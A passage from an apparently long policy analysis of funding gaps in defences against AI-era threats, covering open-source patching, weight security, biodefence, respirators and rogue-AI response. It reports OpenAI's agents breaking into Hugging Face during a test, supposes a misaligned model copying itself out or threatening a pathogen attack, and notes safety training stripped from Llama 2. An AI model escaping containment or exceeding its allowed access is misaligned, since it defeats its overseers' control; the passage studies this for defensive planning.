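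The figures are invented, but real projects have acted as though they faced this problem. The maintainers of curl stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 because they were being swamped with low-quality, AI-generated ones. Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward scheme on 1 October for a similar reason, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Better models have not solved the problem. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that since the spring, maintainers had been struggling with too many genuine findings. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools were all reporting the same flaws.

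AI can also save maintainers time if the people running the scans check the results first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. In the example, cutting the checking time from eight hours to four would let three engineers handle all 60 reports, as hiring a fourth would. The shortage of maintainers' time might therefore ease if AI companies sent better reports with working fixes attached. A donor could reasonably pay maintainers for a year or two and then see whether the queue had shrunk.

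Installing repairs can cost far more than writing them. Kumari, in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, reports an estimate by IBM and Red Hat, which both sell services in this area, for a hypothetical flaw in a common Java component. They assumed that 285,000 business applications might use the vulnerable version, and that updating them one by one would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million, or $2,500 per application. The total for this one flaw is 57 times the AI companies' March gift. Kumari also cites a study in which organisations took 358 days to repair half of the known flaws in their third-party components. If they repaired a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, 94 per cent would still be open after the first month.

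Installing updates in a hurry is also risky. In November 2026, a series of outages hit American aviation, communications and banking. Starks (2026) reports in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* that Trump administration officials blamed patching and saw no evidence of hacking. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees linked the rush to patch to flaws that AI had found. No investigation has confirmed this, and the director of national intelligence called the incidents unrelated. But one would expect such outages if AI sped up the discovery of flaws while the number of people testing updates stayed the same.

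Large companies can pay for their own updates and have good reason to, so donations are better spent on maintainers' time, which is also cheap. Skilled people are scarce, as the OpenSSL account emphasises, but money can buy more hours from part-time contractors who already know the code. Quintin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, argues that corporations should provide both the money and the people. They should, since they profit from the software, and they did after Heartbleed. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, doubts that they will do so again. He told Politico that people may "just not care enough" (quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?*, 2026).

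### Under-resourced operators

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) divides organisations by how they treat security. "Leading-edge" companies such as Google expect well-funded attackers and spend accordingly. "Trailing-edge" organisations run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. They have mostly avoided serious harm because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will remove this protection.

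Their reasoning starts from the attacker's accounts. An attack pays if

pG > c + qF

where p is the chance of success, G the gain, c the cost of the attack, q the chance of arrest and F the cost of being punished. Suppose that p is 20 per cent, an attack takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time, and the expected punishment qF comes to $1,000. The criminal then needs a target worth more than $30,000. If AI cuts the labour cost to $200 and the expected punishment to $400, any target worth more than $3,000 will do. A clinic that could pay a $10,000 ransom used to be safe and is now worth attacking, although it has changed nothing.

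Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks easier to launch and harder to trace. An AI agent can carry out most steps of an attack without supervision, and it can coach people who could not have managed one before. It also removes clues investigators rely on, such as reused code and the hours at which a hacker works. As a result, more people might risk an attack.

AI also shortens the time slow organisations have to update. Attackers can learn roughly where a flaw was from the published fix, but turning that into a working attack used to take considerable skill. One of the two authors built working attacks for several serious flaws within hours, using the published descriptions, the projects' code histories and Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model that is now far behind the best. Slow organisations therefore have to become faster at updating than today's good performers just to stay as safe as they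 were.

The last step of the argument is that these organisations will spend more only after an attack has hurt them, when it will be too late to do so efficiently. Many will be looking for the same few specialists at once, and replacing old systems takes years. Years before its 2017 breach, the credit agency Equifax commissioned an audit that found eight weaknesses in how it installed updates. Equifax set deadlines for fixing them, but intruders still got in through an old web application that staff had failed to update.

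Survey and research findings support the claims that many organisations are badly defended and that early spending works better. A British government survey in 2025 found that 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor login and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year. Murphy and Stone also cite a 2014 study of healthcare organisations by Kwon and Johnson, who found that voluntary spending before an attack was the strongest sign of good security later.

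Murphy and Stone's central prediction was that criminals would move down to smaller and poorer targets, but nobody had measured this when they made it. Since then, the European head of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security services, has told Politico that the company was seeing "more or less" ten times as many incidents as four months earlier. Even if that count is reliable, it doesn't show whether attackers used to ignore the new victims. A better test would compare attack rates on small and large organisations over several years, including victims who don't buy commercial security services.

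One of the two main objections to the prediction is that attackers may have been avoiding hospitals and pipelines because serious damage provokes governments. If so, making attacks cheaper might not make them much more common. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is harder to maintain when there are more attackers, and that attackers can't predict how much damage they will do. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline said afterwards that it had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

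The other objection is that AI helps defenders too. It can list forgotten machines, flag suspicious traffic and check new code. Murphy and Stone accept this and expect defenders to eventually gain the advantage in spotting intruders. Small organisations will get some of the benefit without doing anything, since cloud providers update their customers' software for them. But somebody has to set up a monitoring tool to fit each network. Slow vendors are another obstacle. After Heartbleed, makers of industrial control systems took weeks to pass on a simple fix, and customers of makers that had gone out of business never received one.

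A profit-seeking criminal is also a poor model for a hostile AI system. The 2017 WannaCry attack caused more than $4 billion in losses but collected only about $250,000 in ransom, so even now an attacker's income is little guide to the damage. An AI system trying to disable a region's water supply would attack regardless of how much ransom the utility could pay. Murphy and Stone's argument is a reason to expect more everyday crime against small operators. Defences against that crime would also help against a hostile AI system, but their argument includes no estimate of how much.

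*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) explains why the market has been slow to help hospitals and utilities. They are a small and fragmented group of customers, so security companies have little reason to design products for them, and banks can outbid them for staff. Regulated operators also need staff to supervise a new tool and connect it without interrupting service, and AI credits don't pay for those staff.

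ARPA-H, an American agency that funds speculative health research, is already putting more than $40 million into software that finds and repairs flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is building simulated hospitals to test the results. Ee and Kraprayoon want similar programmes for water, ports and electricity, and suggest that governments promise in advance to buy tools that work. They also want governments to pay engineers to work inside small operators until the tools are running.

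A donor could make a visible start by funding the engineers. If one engineer costs $200,000 and can help 20 utilities a year, the cost is $10,000 per utility, and a $10 million gift would cover 1,000 utilities for a year. But the United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so reaching all of them would cost $500 million, not including the cost of replacing old controllers. A foundation can fund enough of this work to find out whether it succeeds and what it costs. Murphy and Stone note that American federal grants for local cybersecurity go to state and local governments, which leaves out private operators, including many hospitals.

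### AI developers and their model weights

Small utilities are badly defended because they have little money, whereas AI developers have plenty but may not spend enough of it on protecting model weights.

RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for AI models' weights in a 2024 report. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company should be able to stop. Jeffrey Ladish explained the levels that February in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, before RAND finished the report.

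| Level | Attacker the company can stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An individual making random attempts |
| 2 | Opportunistic criminals, such as those who send ransomware or mass scam emails |
| 3 | A well-resourced group without a state behind it |
| 4 | A state making a moderate effort, or a top state with higher priorities |
| 5 | A top state that badly wants the weights |

RAND described a level 3 attack as about ten professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, and a level 5 attack as about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic and now runs the research group Palisade, guessed that most leading developers' security was between levels 2 and 3. He thought they needed level 5 because states would make the best models a top-priority target.

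His examples show why level 5 is difficult. Chinese spies obtained plans for the American F-35 fighter through less secure suppliers, even though the government had strong reasons to protect the aircraft. AI developers also have long supply chains, which include the volunteers who maintain the open-source software they use. In 2022, Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that Ladish described as almost teenagers, stole source code and 71,000 employees' login details from the chipmaker Nvidia, mainly by tricking people.

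Ladish guessed that level 5 security would take about a third of a company's total budget, but warned that the figure wasn't well calibrated. For a company that spends $30 billion a year, that would be $10 billion. A cost that large would explain why no company has bought the protection, but the guess is nearly three years old and isn't an engineering estimate. Ladish also reported RAND's view that some of the necessary research might take as long as five years.

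Outsiders can't easily tell how secure AI companies are in late 2026, because the companies keep the details of their defences private, for good reason, and no official body rates them on RAND's scale. Security teams have grown. Anthropic had two part-time security staff in 2022 and a few dozen by early 2024. In May 2025 it announced stronger protection for its weights, meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers but not the most sophisticated state operations, which would be about level 3 on that scale. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed a different weakness. Nobody stole any weights, but a developer that can't keep its own agents inside a test will have trouble stopping a misaligned model from copying itself out.

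Companies have reason to guard their weights because the weights are extremely valuable. Ladish thought this might be enough to get some of them to level 3 or even level 4, but not to level 5, because a company that spends a third of its budget on security will fall behind rivals that don't. Companies wouldn't lose ground to each other if they all spent that much, but none can count on the others to do so. A company would also bear only part of the harm if its model were stolen.

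The developers also form a weakest-link system. If four companies have similar models and three of them reach level 5, a foreign state can still steal the fourth company's model. Only a rule that applied to all four would prevent this, which is one reason Ladish wants a partnership between governments and companies. Government agencies also know more than anyone else about how other states attack.

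Donors can't buy level 5 security for AI companies. On Ladish's guess, a $100 million gift would cover 1 per cent of one large company's annual bill, and it would be strange for a charity to pay the security costs of a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Donors can instead pay for research, such as designs for computers that run a model without exposing its weights to the staff who operate them. Every developer could adopt a published design, so this also helps with the problem of the weakest company. Donors can also pay for standards and for independent examiners to test companies against them. RAND's levels are an encouraging precedent, since Google DeepMind used them in its safety framework within a year. A legislature that wanted to require level 4 or 5 would need a definition of it, though a standard alone doesn't make anyone spend the money.

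*Hot Take: Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that better security would give companies and countries more reason to race to build very powerful AI. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one. If theft were impossible, the first to build a very powerful system could dominate the rest. Each improvement in security moves the world towards the second case.

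The size of this effect depends on how much a theft costs the victim. Suppose a model is worth V to its developer, the chance of theft is t, and a theft destroys a share s of the value. The developer can expect

V(1 − ts)

Suppose an AI developer would earn $100 billion if its model were not stolen, and better security cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 10 per cent. If a theft would destroy 90 per cent of that value, better security raises the expected return from $55 billion to $91 billion, which gives the developer a strong incentive to race. If a theft would destroy 20 per cent, the expected return rises only from $90 billion to $98 billion, so the added incentive is weaker.

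Investors seem to believe something closer to the lower figure. According to the post, it is puzzling that OpenAI could raise $40 billion when several governments could probably steal whatever it built. A likely explanation is that a spy agency with a copy of the weights can't easily take away the company's customers, who also pay for reliable service, computing power and the next model. If so, weak security is doing little to slow the race, so better security would do little to speed it up. The objection is more convincing for governments that want a military advantage, because a rival's copy could cancel most of that advantage.

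The post leaves out misuse and concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries about it. Most of the reply comes from Ladish, whose group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. Whoever stole a more powerful model could do the same. A thief is also likely to be less careful than the original developer, and may be stealing because it feels pressure to catch up. On balance the reply is stronger, because the harm from a stolen model is fairly direct and the extra racing is speculative. Donors to alignment research also have a reason to care about this part of hardening, because alignment work on a model does little good once someone has stolen the weights and retrained it.

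The table is current as of late November 2026. "Funded" means somebody already pays for most of the work. The ratings are judgements, because nobody publishes totals for these needs.

| Need | Who pays, November 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in open-source software | AI companies, through credits and their own scans | Funded |
| Checking reports and repairing open-source code | Volunteers' own time, company memberships, the $12.5 million gift, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency | Partly funded |
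| Installing repairs at large companies | The companies | Funded, but slow |
| AI security tools for small operators | OpenAI and AWS, through temporary credits | Funded for now |
| Tools designed for hospitals | ARPA-H, more than $40 million | Partly funded |
| Similar tools for water, ports and electricity | No programme on the scale of ARPA-H's | Largely unfunded |
| Engineers and new equipment for small operators | Operators' customers, some government grants | Largely unfunded |
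| Protecting weights from criminals (levels 1 to 3) | AI companies | Funded |
| Protecting weights from top states (level 5) | AI companies, as far as competition allows | Largely unfunded |
| Shared research, standards and examiners for weight security | AI companies, research organisations such as RAND | Partly funded |

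## Gaps in biological defence and in plans for a rogue AI system

Governments have funded biological defence for decades, mainly by developing and buying vaccines and drugs. Much of this work prepares for known diseases, such as anthrax and influenza, but someone designing a pathogen to cause a pandemic could choose one that no existing drug treats. It is not even clear which agency would be in charge of stopping an AI system running outside its developer's control.

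### How much biodefence money is for engineered pandemics

General biodefence covers anthrax attacks, bird flu and Ebola outbreaks abroad. Defence against engineered pandemics covers only contagious pathogens that somebody has built or altered to do as much harm as possible.

*Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), estimates what four American health agencies need between 2025 and 2029 to develop, buy and stockpile vaccines, drugs and tests for civilians. It gives a detailed breakdown by threat.

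| Purpose | Five-year need | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known agents that an attacker might use, such as anthrax and smallpox | $7.3 billion | 11% |
| Emerging diseases, of which pandemic influenza is $15.7 billion | $21.5 billion | 32% |
| Work that applies to many threats | $22.5 billion | 34% |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats | $3.6 billion | 5% |
| Support and other costs | $12.1 billion | 18% |
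| Total | $66.9 billion | 100% |

Most of these figures are requests. Congress approved the 2025 figures and the president proposed the 2026 ones, but for 2027 to 2029 the agencies estimated what they would need if nothing else competed for the money. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare* puts the request for those three years at $53.5 billion, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat. BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop countermeasures, would go from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, an increase Congress is unlikely to grant.

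ASPR staff sorted the funding by pathogen and put each pathogen in one group. Ebola and its relatives are grouped with potential weapons because the Department of Homeland Security lists them as threats, although their outbreaks have been natural. Broad-spectrum antibiotics are counted under emerging diseases, although they would also help after an attack. Engineered pathogens have no row of their own, so their share of the funding can only be estimated within rough limits.

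The low figure is $5.5 billion, or 8 per cent of the total. It covers smallpox, plague and the Ebola family, and is what remains of the $7.3 billion for known agents after excluding anthrax, botulism and two bacterial diseases that rarely pass between people. Adding everything in the row for many threats gives a high figure of $28 billion, or 42 per cent. The high figure is generous because that row includes items such as blood products, but it leaves out influenza vaccine technology that might be adapted to a new virus. Both figures exclude military programmes and emergency funds.

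The labels can also change quickly. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health spent about $590 million, or 21 per cent, of its $2.85 billion in this budget on work that applies to many threats. Under the president's 2026 proposal the share would rise to 59 per cent, almost entirely because of a new $1.7 billion line called "pandemic preparedness". That name doesn't show how much of the money, if any, would go to defences against an engineered virus.

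Older figures sort the money by purpose instead of by disease. FAS's *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* cites a total of more than $36 billion, of which only 2 per cent went on preventing other states and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. According to Axios' *Hypothetical Disease X drives real spending* (2024), the US defence budget proposed for 2025 included $42 million for early warning of new pathogens, including deliberately engineered ones. This is one of the few budget lines that name engineered pathogens, and it is small. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) called for a single federal biodefence budget, which would reduce the need to piece spending together from separate sources.

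Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* argues that donors are needed because most government money does not target the most extreme pandemics. It quotes a former senior American policymaker as saying that "without philanthropists funding work in this area, it's not going to get funded". ASPR's table is consistent with that but can't confirm it, and Founders Pledge raises money for such work.

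Some critics have complained that biodefence gets too much money. Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that in 2006 the National Institutes of Health spent $1.77 billion on biodefence research and $3.1 billion on all other infectious diseases except HIV, and that those other diseases killed about 160,000 Americans a year. He also criticised the strategy of developing a separate drug for each pathogen. People who worry about engineered pandemics share that criticism, because an attacker can always choose a different pathogen.

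### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens before making the DNA. If there is a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want it.

Screening adds a small cost to each order. In an invented example, if a company takes 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1 per cent of them, and a biologist paid $60 an hour spends an hour on each flagged order, the checks cost $60,000 a year, or 60 cents an order. A rival that skips the checks saves that money and delivers sooner, but a would-be attacker would also prefer to order from it. Everyone's protection therefore depends on the company with the weakest checks, just as it depends on the AI developer with the weakest security.

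Synthesis companies pay for most screening themselves. Donors have paid for shared tools. Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* lists a $3 million grant to help launch IBBIS, an international organisation that works on practical safeguards for the life sciences. Coefficient Giving also funds work on better screening methods and on how to write screening into regulation.

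The United States has no rule requiring every seller of synthetic DNA to screen orders. In 2024 the government told researchers to spend federal grants only with companies that screen, but this policy did not cover private buyers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Only a legislature can close that gap, and someone will then have to check that sellers comply. Donors can pay for drafting the law and for independent tests of whether companies do what they promise.

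### Early detection by sequencing

Systems like SecureBio's, which read all the genetic material in a sample, matter most for a disease that spreads for a long time without symptoms, as HIV did.

In *The Four Pillars*, an essay on defences that should work against any pathogen, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, sets the target of recognising a new pathogen at least a month before most people would have caught it. If infections double every three days, they double ten times in a month and grow about 1,000-fold, so detectors have to find the pathogen by the time roughly one person in 1,000 has had it. He thinks initial programmes could do this for less than about $100 million a year.

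The RAND study *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much sequencing the United States would need. It recommends sequencing 145 billion short stretches of genetic code a day from aircraft toilet waste at ten major airports, and 16 million longer stretches a day from the noses of 10,000 volunteers. If each short stretch were 150 letters long and sequencing cost $2 per billion letters, the airport sequencing would cost about $16 million a year, excluding staff, transport and computing. $100 million therefore looks plausible for a national system, but not for a global one.

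The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant to SecureBio would cover about a sixth of that for one year. American health and defence agencies also pay for disease surveillance, and CSIS's *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* describes a working group, launched in late 2025, whose recommendations to the government included better biological surveillance. This is the least neglected of the four measures, but it has no long-term funder at the scale the RAND study describes.

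A month's warning is useful only if officials act on it. If a virus were spreading silently, they would have to close airports based on a laboratory result, before hospitals saw a rise in patients. Donors could help by paying someone to work out in advance which results should trigger which actions.

### Stockpiles of reusable respirators

An elastomeric respirator is a rubbery mask with replaceable filters that seals against the face. Its protection factor is the ratio of particles outside the mask to particles inside, so a factor of 100 means the mask stops 99 per cent of particles. *The Four Pillars* compares elastomeric respirators with the alternatives.

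| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Cost per person per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | 5 to 10 cents | 5 to 10 cents |
| Disposable N95 | 10 to 100 | 50 cents to $1 | 25 to 50 cents |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100 to 1,000 or more | $20 to $80 | 10 to 50 cents |
| Powered respirator with a fan | About 10,000 | $600 to $2,500 | $5 to $15 |

If the mask also filters the air its wearer breathes out, particles travelling between two mask wearers pass through two filters. Each mask lets through a hundredth of the particles, so a ten-thousandth get from one person's lungs to the other's. Snyder-Beattie thinks this might stop even the most contagious virus imaginable, because there is a limit to how many particles a person can breathe out.

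One proposal would give respirators first to the people who have to leave home to run power plants, water systems and hospitals. Estimates of how many such workers the United States needs range from 12 million to 45 million. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) describes a "Wildfire" pandemic, in which justified fear of a lethal virus causes essential services to break down. Respirators give these workers some reason to keep coming to work.

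He estimates that a stockpile of 30 million masks would cost less than $500 million. He told 80,000 Hours that he was reasonably confident of getting the price down to $10 a mask, which would bring the total to $300 million. With a shelf life of 20 years, each mask would then cost 50 cents a year. He says that masks for every American would be two orders of magnitude cheaper than missile defence, on which the United States spends about $10 billion a year. Masks for 340 million people would cost $170 million a year, about a sixtieth of the missile budget, so he exaggerates a little, but they would still be far cheaper.

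BARDA paid for research behind one of the best mask designs, a single piece of moulded silicone that can go in a dishwasher. At the time of the interview, Snyder-Beattie's team was in the very early stages of setting up a nonprofit to make and distribute masks. Since the government has already helped pay for a good design, the large gap is in producing and stockpiling tens of millions of masks.

### Air disinfection

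People have to take off their masks to eat and sleep, so they also need rooms with clean air. Filters remove airborne particles. Far-ultraviolet lamps damage germs with light that barely gets through the outer layer of human skin. Certain vapours, including the propylene glycol in theatrical fog machines, kill germs by drying them out and breaking their membranes.

Engineers compare these methods by the fresh air that would have the same effect. In a room where an infected person keeps breathing out virus, the concentration settles at a level proportional to

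1/(a + e)

where a is how many times an hour ventilation replaces the air, and e is the equivalent number that disinfection adds. Patel and colleagues recommend 2.5 equivalent air changes an hour for vital workplaces. In a room that already gets one, the concentration would fall to 1/3.5, or 29 per cent of what it was. That is far weaker than a good respirator, but nobody has to wear it.

Glycol vapour might do better. In experiments in the 1940s, it reduced airborne germs by up to 10,000-fold, but Snyder-Beattie expects about a 30-fold reduction in a real building, because fresh air keeps carrying the vapour away. The United States already makes enough of a closely related chemical, used to process natural gas, to treat all its industrial floor space. He thinks the vapour is very safe but wants more studies of people who breathe it for long periods.

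*The Four Pillars* estimates that it would cost only $5 million to $10 million a year to develop and test instructions that ordinary people could follow to protect a building within two weeks. Installing equipment everywhere would cost much more, since far-ultraviolet lamps still sell for hundreds of dollars each. Founders Pledge has investigated ultraviolet disinfection as an area for grants, and ARPA-H has started a programme on cleaner indoor air. Less seems to have been done on emergency planning. Somebody would have to find out who owns the glycol, who could redirect it and how it would reach homes, which Snyder-Beattie described in the interview as an unsolved problem.

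### The case for cheap physical protection

Snyder-Beattie estimates in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* that more than 95 per cent of catastrophic biological risk comes from attacks on people rather than on crops or the environment. He argues that any pathogen, however cleverly designed, has to get into a human body. A defender who blocks the air route therefore doesn't need to know which pathogen is coming, but one who stockpiles vaccines does. The United States spent more than $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after 2001, while a researcher later made a related virus for about $100,000, a cost ratio of 10,000 to one in the attacker's favour.

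He thinks the first three parts of his plan (masks, protected buildings and detection) might be ready by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion, or about 1.5 per cent of the five-year need in ASPR's table. These parts are meant to provide time for the fourth, vaccines and drugs, which would still have to end the pandemic. He says that fewer than 100 people work full time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. To explain why he works on biology instead of AI, he supposes a 30 per cent chance of extinction from AI and 1 to 3 per cent from biology. Biology would then have to be 10 to 30 times better on tractability and neglectedness combined to be as high a priority as AI, and he believes it can be.

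He also argues that a misaligned AI system might use a pathogen, or threaten to, because disease can't hurt it. If people could survive the attack, the threat would give it less leverage. A respirator therefore counts as hardening against AI, although people could justify buying one without mentioning AI.

A plausible but bad reason for this neglect is that American countermeasure agencies exist mainly to develop medical products, so an official responsible for getting vaccines approved won't be fired for failing to stockpile masks. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* argues for removing unnecessary limits on what the agencies' research arms may fund, and for having ASPR regularly look for promising technologies that aren't drugs.

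But there may also be a good reason, since people might not wear the respirators. The RAND study assumes "a near-best-case societal response", in which officials act fast and the public widely complies, because it was meant to test whether the equipment could work at all. The response to Covid-19 gave little reason to expect this. The respirators are uncomfortable, they muffle speech, condensation collects inside, and they don't seal over a beard.

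Small lapses matter a great deal. Say that each infected person would infect 15 others without protection, roughly as with measles, and that people wear masks for a share f of the time they spend together. If they all take them off at the same moments, such as meals, and infection is proportional to the virus that gets through, the remaining transmission is

1 − f + f/10,000

| Share of shared time with masks on | Reduction in transmission | People each case infects |
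|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000-fold | 0.0015 |
| 99% | 99-fold | 0.15 |
| 95% | 20-fold | 0.75 |
| 90% | 10-fold | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2-fold | 7.5 |

An outbreak shrinks only if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, which in this scenario requires people to wear masks more than 93 per cent of the time. If they wear them 90 per cent of the time, the outbreak keeps growing. Spending money to raise the masks' protection factor from 100 to 1,000 would then make almost no difference, because people would still infect each other when they took their masks off, such as to eat lunch.

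By the same calculation, modest air cleaning would do more for these workers than a perfect mask. If the canteen's air is cleaned to the level in the RAND study, the unmasked 10 per cent causes 29 per cent as many infections as it otherwise would, and each case infects about 0.43 people instead of 1.5.

Snyder-Beattie answers that people will be highly motivated when infection means near-certain death. He points to SARS, which was deadlier than Covid-19 and which places such as South Korea contained. I find this persuasive for a disease that kills quickly and visibly, and Covid-19 partly supports him, since the American stockpile never had enough masks for essential workers. It doesn't help with a virus that spreads before causing symptoms, because people would have to start wearing masks while everyone around them still looked well. It is also less convincing for mirror bacteria, hypothetical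 organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. They could persist in soil and dust, so there would be no infected person whose mask could filter them at the source, and Snyder-Beattie is less sure that a factor of 100 would be enough against them.

Given this objection, a donor should expect less benefit from the masks, and much less in some scenarios, but they are still not a bad purchase. A donor could first buy respirators for 5,000 water and power workers, which would cost $250,000 at $50 each. Unannounced drills would then show how many workers wore them properly through a whole shift, which is a better guide to the value of 30 million masks than any argument about motivation.

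### Rosalind Biodefense

AI companies have entered biodefence much as they entered cybersecurity, by offering access to their models. In May 2026 OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which offers access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company sponsors access for approved developers building tools for screening, early detection, outbreak modelling and protection that doesn't rely on drugs. It also opened the model to selected American and allied government teams.

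Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is examining how the model can help it find better candidates for drugs and other countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes faster. The vaccine coalition CEPI has access to it for its effort to develop epidemic vaccines within 100 days. In June OpenAI published an action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026).

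OpenAI gives no dollar value for the programme, so nobody can add it to a total of biodefence spending. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* describes the offer to developers as free use of the model, and the value of that differs widely between the four measures. It may help a laboratory sort billions of fragments of genetic code, but it does less for a charity stockpiling respirators, which needs moulds, silicone and lorries. The programme therefore weakens the case for donating to biodefence software and leaves the case for physical stockpiles largely unchanged.

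OpenAI also contributes to the danger. Since July 2025 it has treated some of its models as highly capable in biology, a level at which it adds safeguards against misuse. Giving defenders early access is a sensible response, and probably cheap for the company, but it doesn't show how far the defenders' gains offset the attackers'.

### Who would stop a rogue AI system

Responders to a rogue AI system would have to notice that it was running somewhere its developer didn't control, get the owners of many data centres to act together, and switch it off, while keeping hospitals and other essential services going. Several bodies are each responsible for part of this work.

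AI developers monitor their own systems and have a strong incentive to pay for it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the model's weights never left OpenAI, so the company could end the incident by stopping its own machines. Ending an incident would be much harder if the weights were on somebody else's computers. Cloud companies could then see unusual use of their hardware, and national cyber agencies might see break-ins, but both look mainly for crime and espionage.

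Some governments now require AI developers to report incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes large developers tell the state's emergency office about certain incidents, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but the law gives the office no power to shut a system down. The European Union's AI Office can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, but this does little about a copy that the developer no longer controls. The tests that President Trump ordered in June take place before a model's release, so they are meant to prevent incidents rather than respond to them.

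Coordinating data centres is harder still. The American cyber agency, CISA, can warn everyone, but its binding orders apply only to civilian federal agencies. It practised with industry in June 2024, when it brought together more than 50 specialists for a four-hour exercise about a cyber incident involving an AI system. The exercise was useful practice for responding to an attack on an AI system, but it is only partly relevant to an attack carried out by an AI system.

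Rehearsal might make the plan much more likely to work. Suppose that 20 data centre companies all have to act within an hour, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so. If their failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 36 per cent (0.95 to the power of 20), so the plan would probably fail even though no company would look badly prepared. If each company had a duty officer who knew the caller and had done the drill, and this raised its chance to 99.5 per cent, the chance that all 20 succeed would be 90 per cent.

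The US government also has shutdown powers, though legislators wrote them for other emergencies. Courts can let the FBI remove malicious software from private machines, as it did from hundreds of routers that Volt Typhoon had taken over. The president can close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. A lawyer could argue that either power covers a rogue AI system, but it would be better to settle the question before such a system began to spread. Responders would also have to agree on what was happening, which an intelligent opponent could make harder. Even without one, officials and members of Congress were still disputing after November's outages whether the incidents had a common cause.

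Perhaps no single agency has both the budget and the authority for all three jobs. Governments classify many of their emergency plans, so a secret plan could exist, but it would be of limited use if data centre operators had never seen it. The 2026 paper on managing loss-of-control incidents treats this preparation as still to be done, and the small grant to CNAS described earlier paid for research on it.

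The main obstacle is probably legal authority, not money. Forty specialists at $300,000 each, plus $4 million for exercises, would cost $16 million a year, less than SecureBio's grant. A foundation could pay for the whole team, but it couldn't give the team the right to enter a data centre or cut off a paying customer. It could pay for lawyers to draft those powers and for exercises that show ministers the limits of existing ones. The drafting needs care, because a mechanism for switching off a country's data centres would attract hackers and tempt a government that wanted to silence its critics.

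In biodefence, the law makes ASPR responsible for planning countermeasures and requires a new five-year budget every March. The agency has not always met that deadline. After the March 2024 budget, the next came out in July 2026. Still, anyone who thinks ASPR should buy fewer flu drugs and more respirators can see which budget lines to dispute and knows whom to lobby. A donor to biodefence can buy equipment or try to change an agency's priorities. For rogue AI systems, a donor may do more good by funding efforts to get a government to say publicly who is responsible.

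The table is current as of late November 2026 and uses the same ratings as the one for software and essential services. Secret plans, if they exist, could change the ratings for the last three entries.

| Need | Who pays, November 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and drugs for known threats | US health agencies, at about half of what they say they need | Partly funded |
| Tools for screening DNA orders | Synthesis companies, Founders Pledge, Coefficient Giving | Partly funded |
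| Checking that every seller screens | Needs a law first | Largely unfunded |
| Early detection by sequencing | OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving, US health and defence agencies | Partly funded |
| Reusable respirators for essential workers | BARDA for design, Coefficient Giving for early planning | Largely unfunded |
| Research on air disinfection | ARPA-H, philanthropists | Partly funded |
| Emergency plans for disinfecting buildings | Philanthropists, on a small scale | Largely unfunded |
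| AI models for biodefence researchers | OpenAI, through free access | Funded for now |
| Detecting a rogue AI system inside its developer | AI developers | Funded |
| Detecting one elsewhere | Cloud companies and cyber agencies, as part of other work | Partly funded |
| Coordinating data centres in an emergency | Unclear | Probably unfunded |
| Shutdown plans and exercises | Small research grants, occasional government exercises | Largely unfunded |

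## Whether donations change how much is done, and how soon

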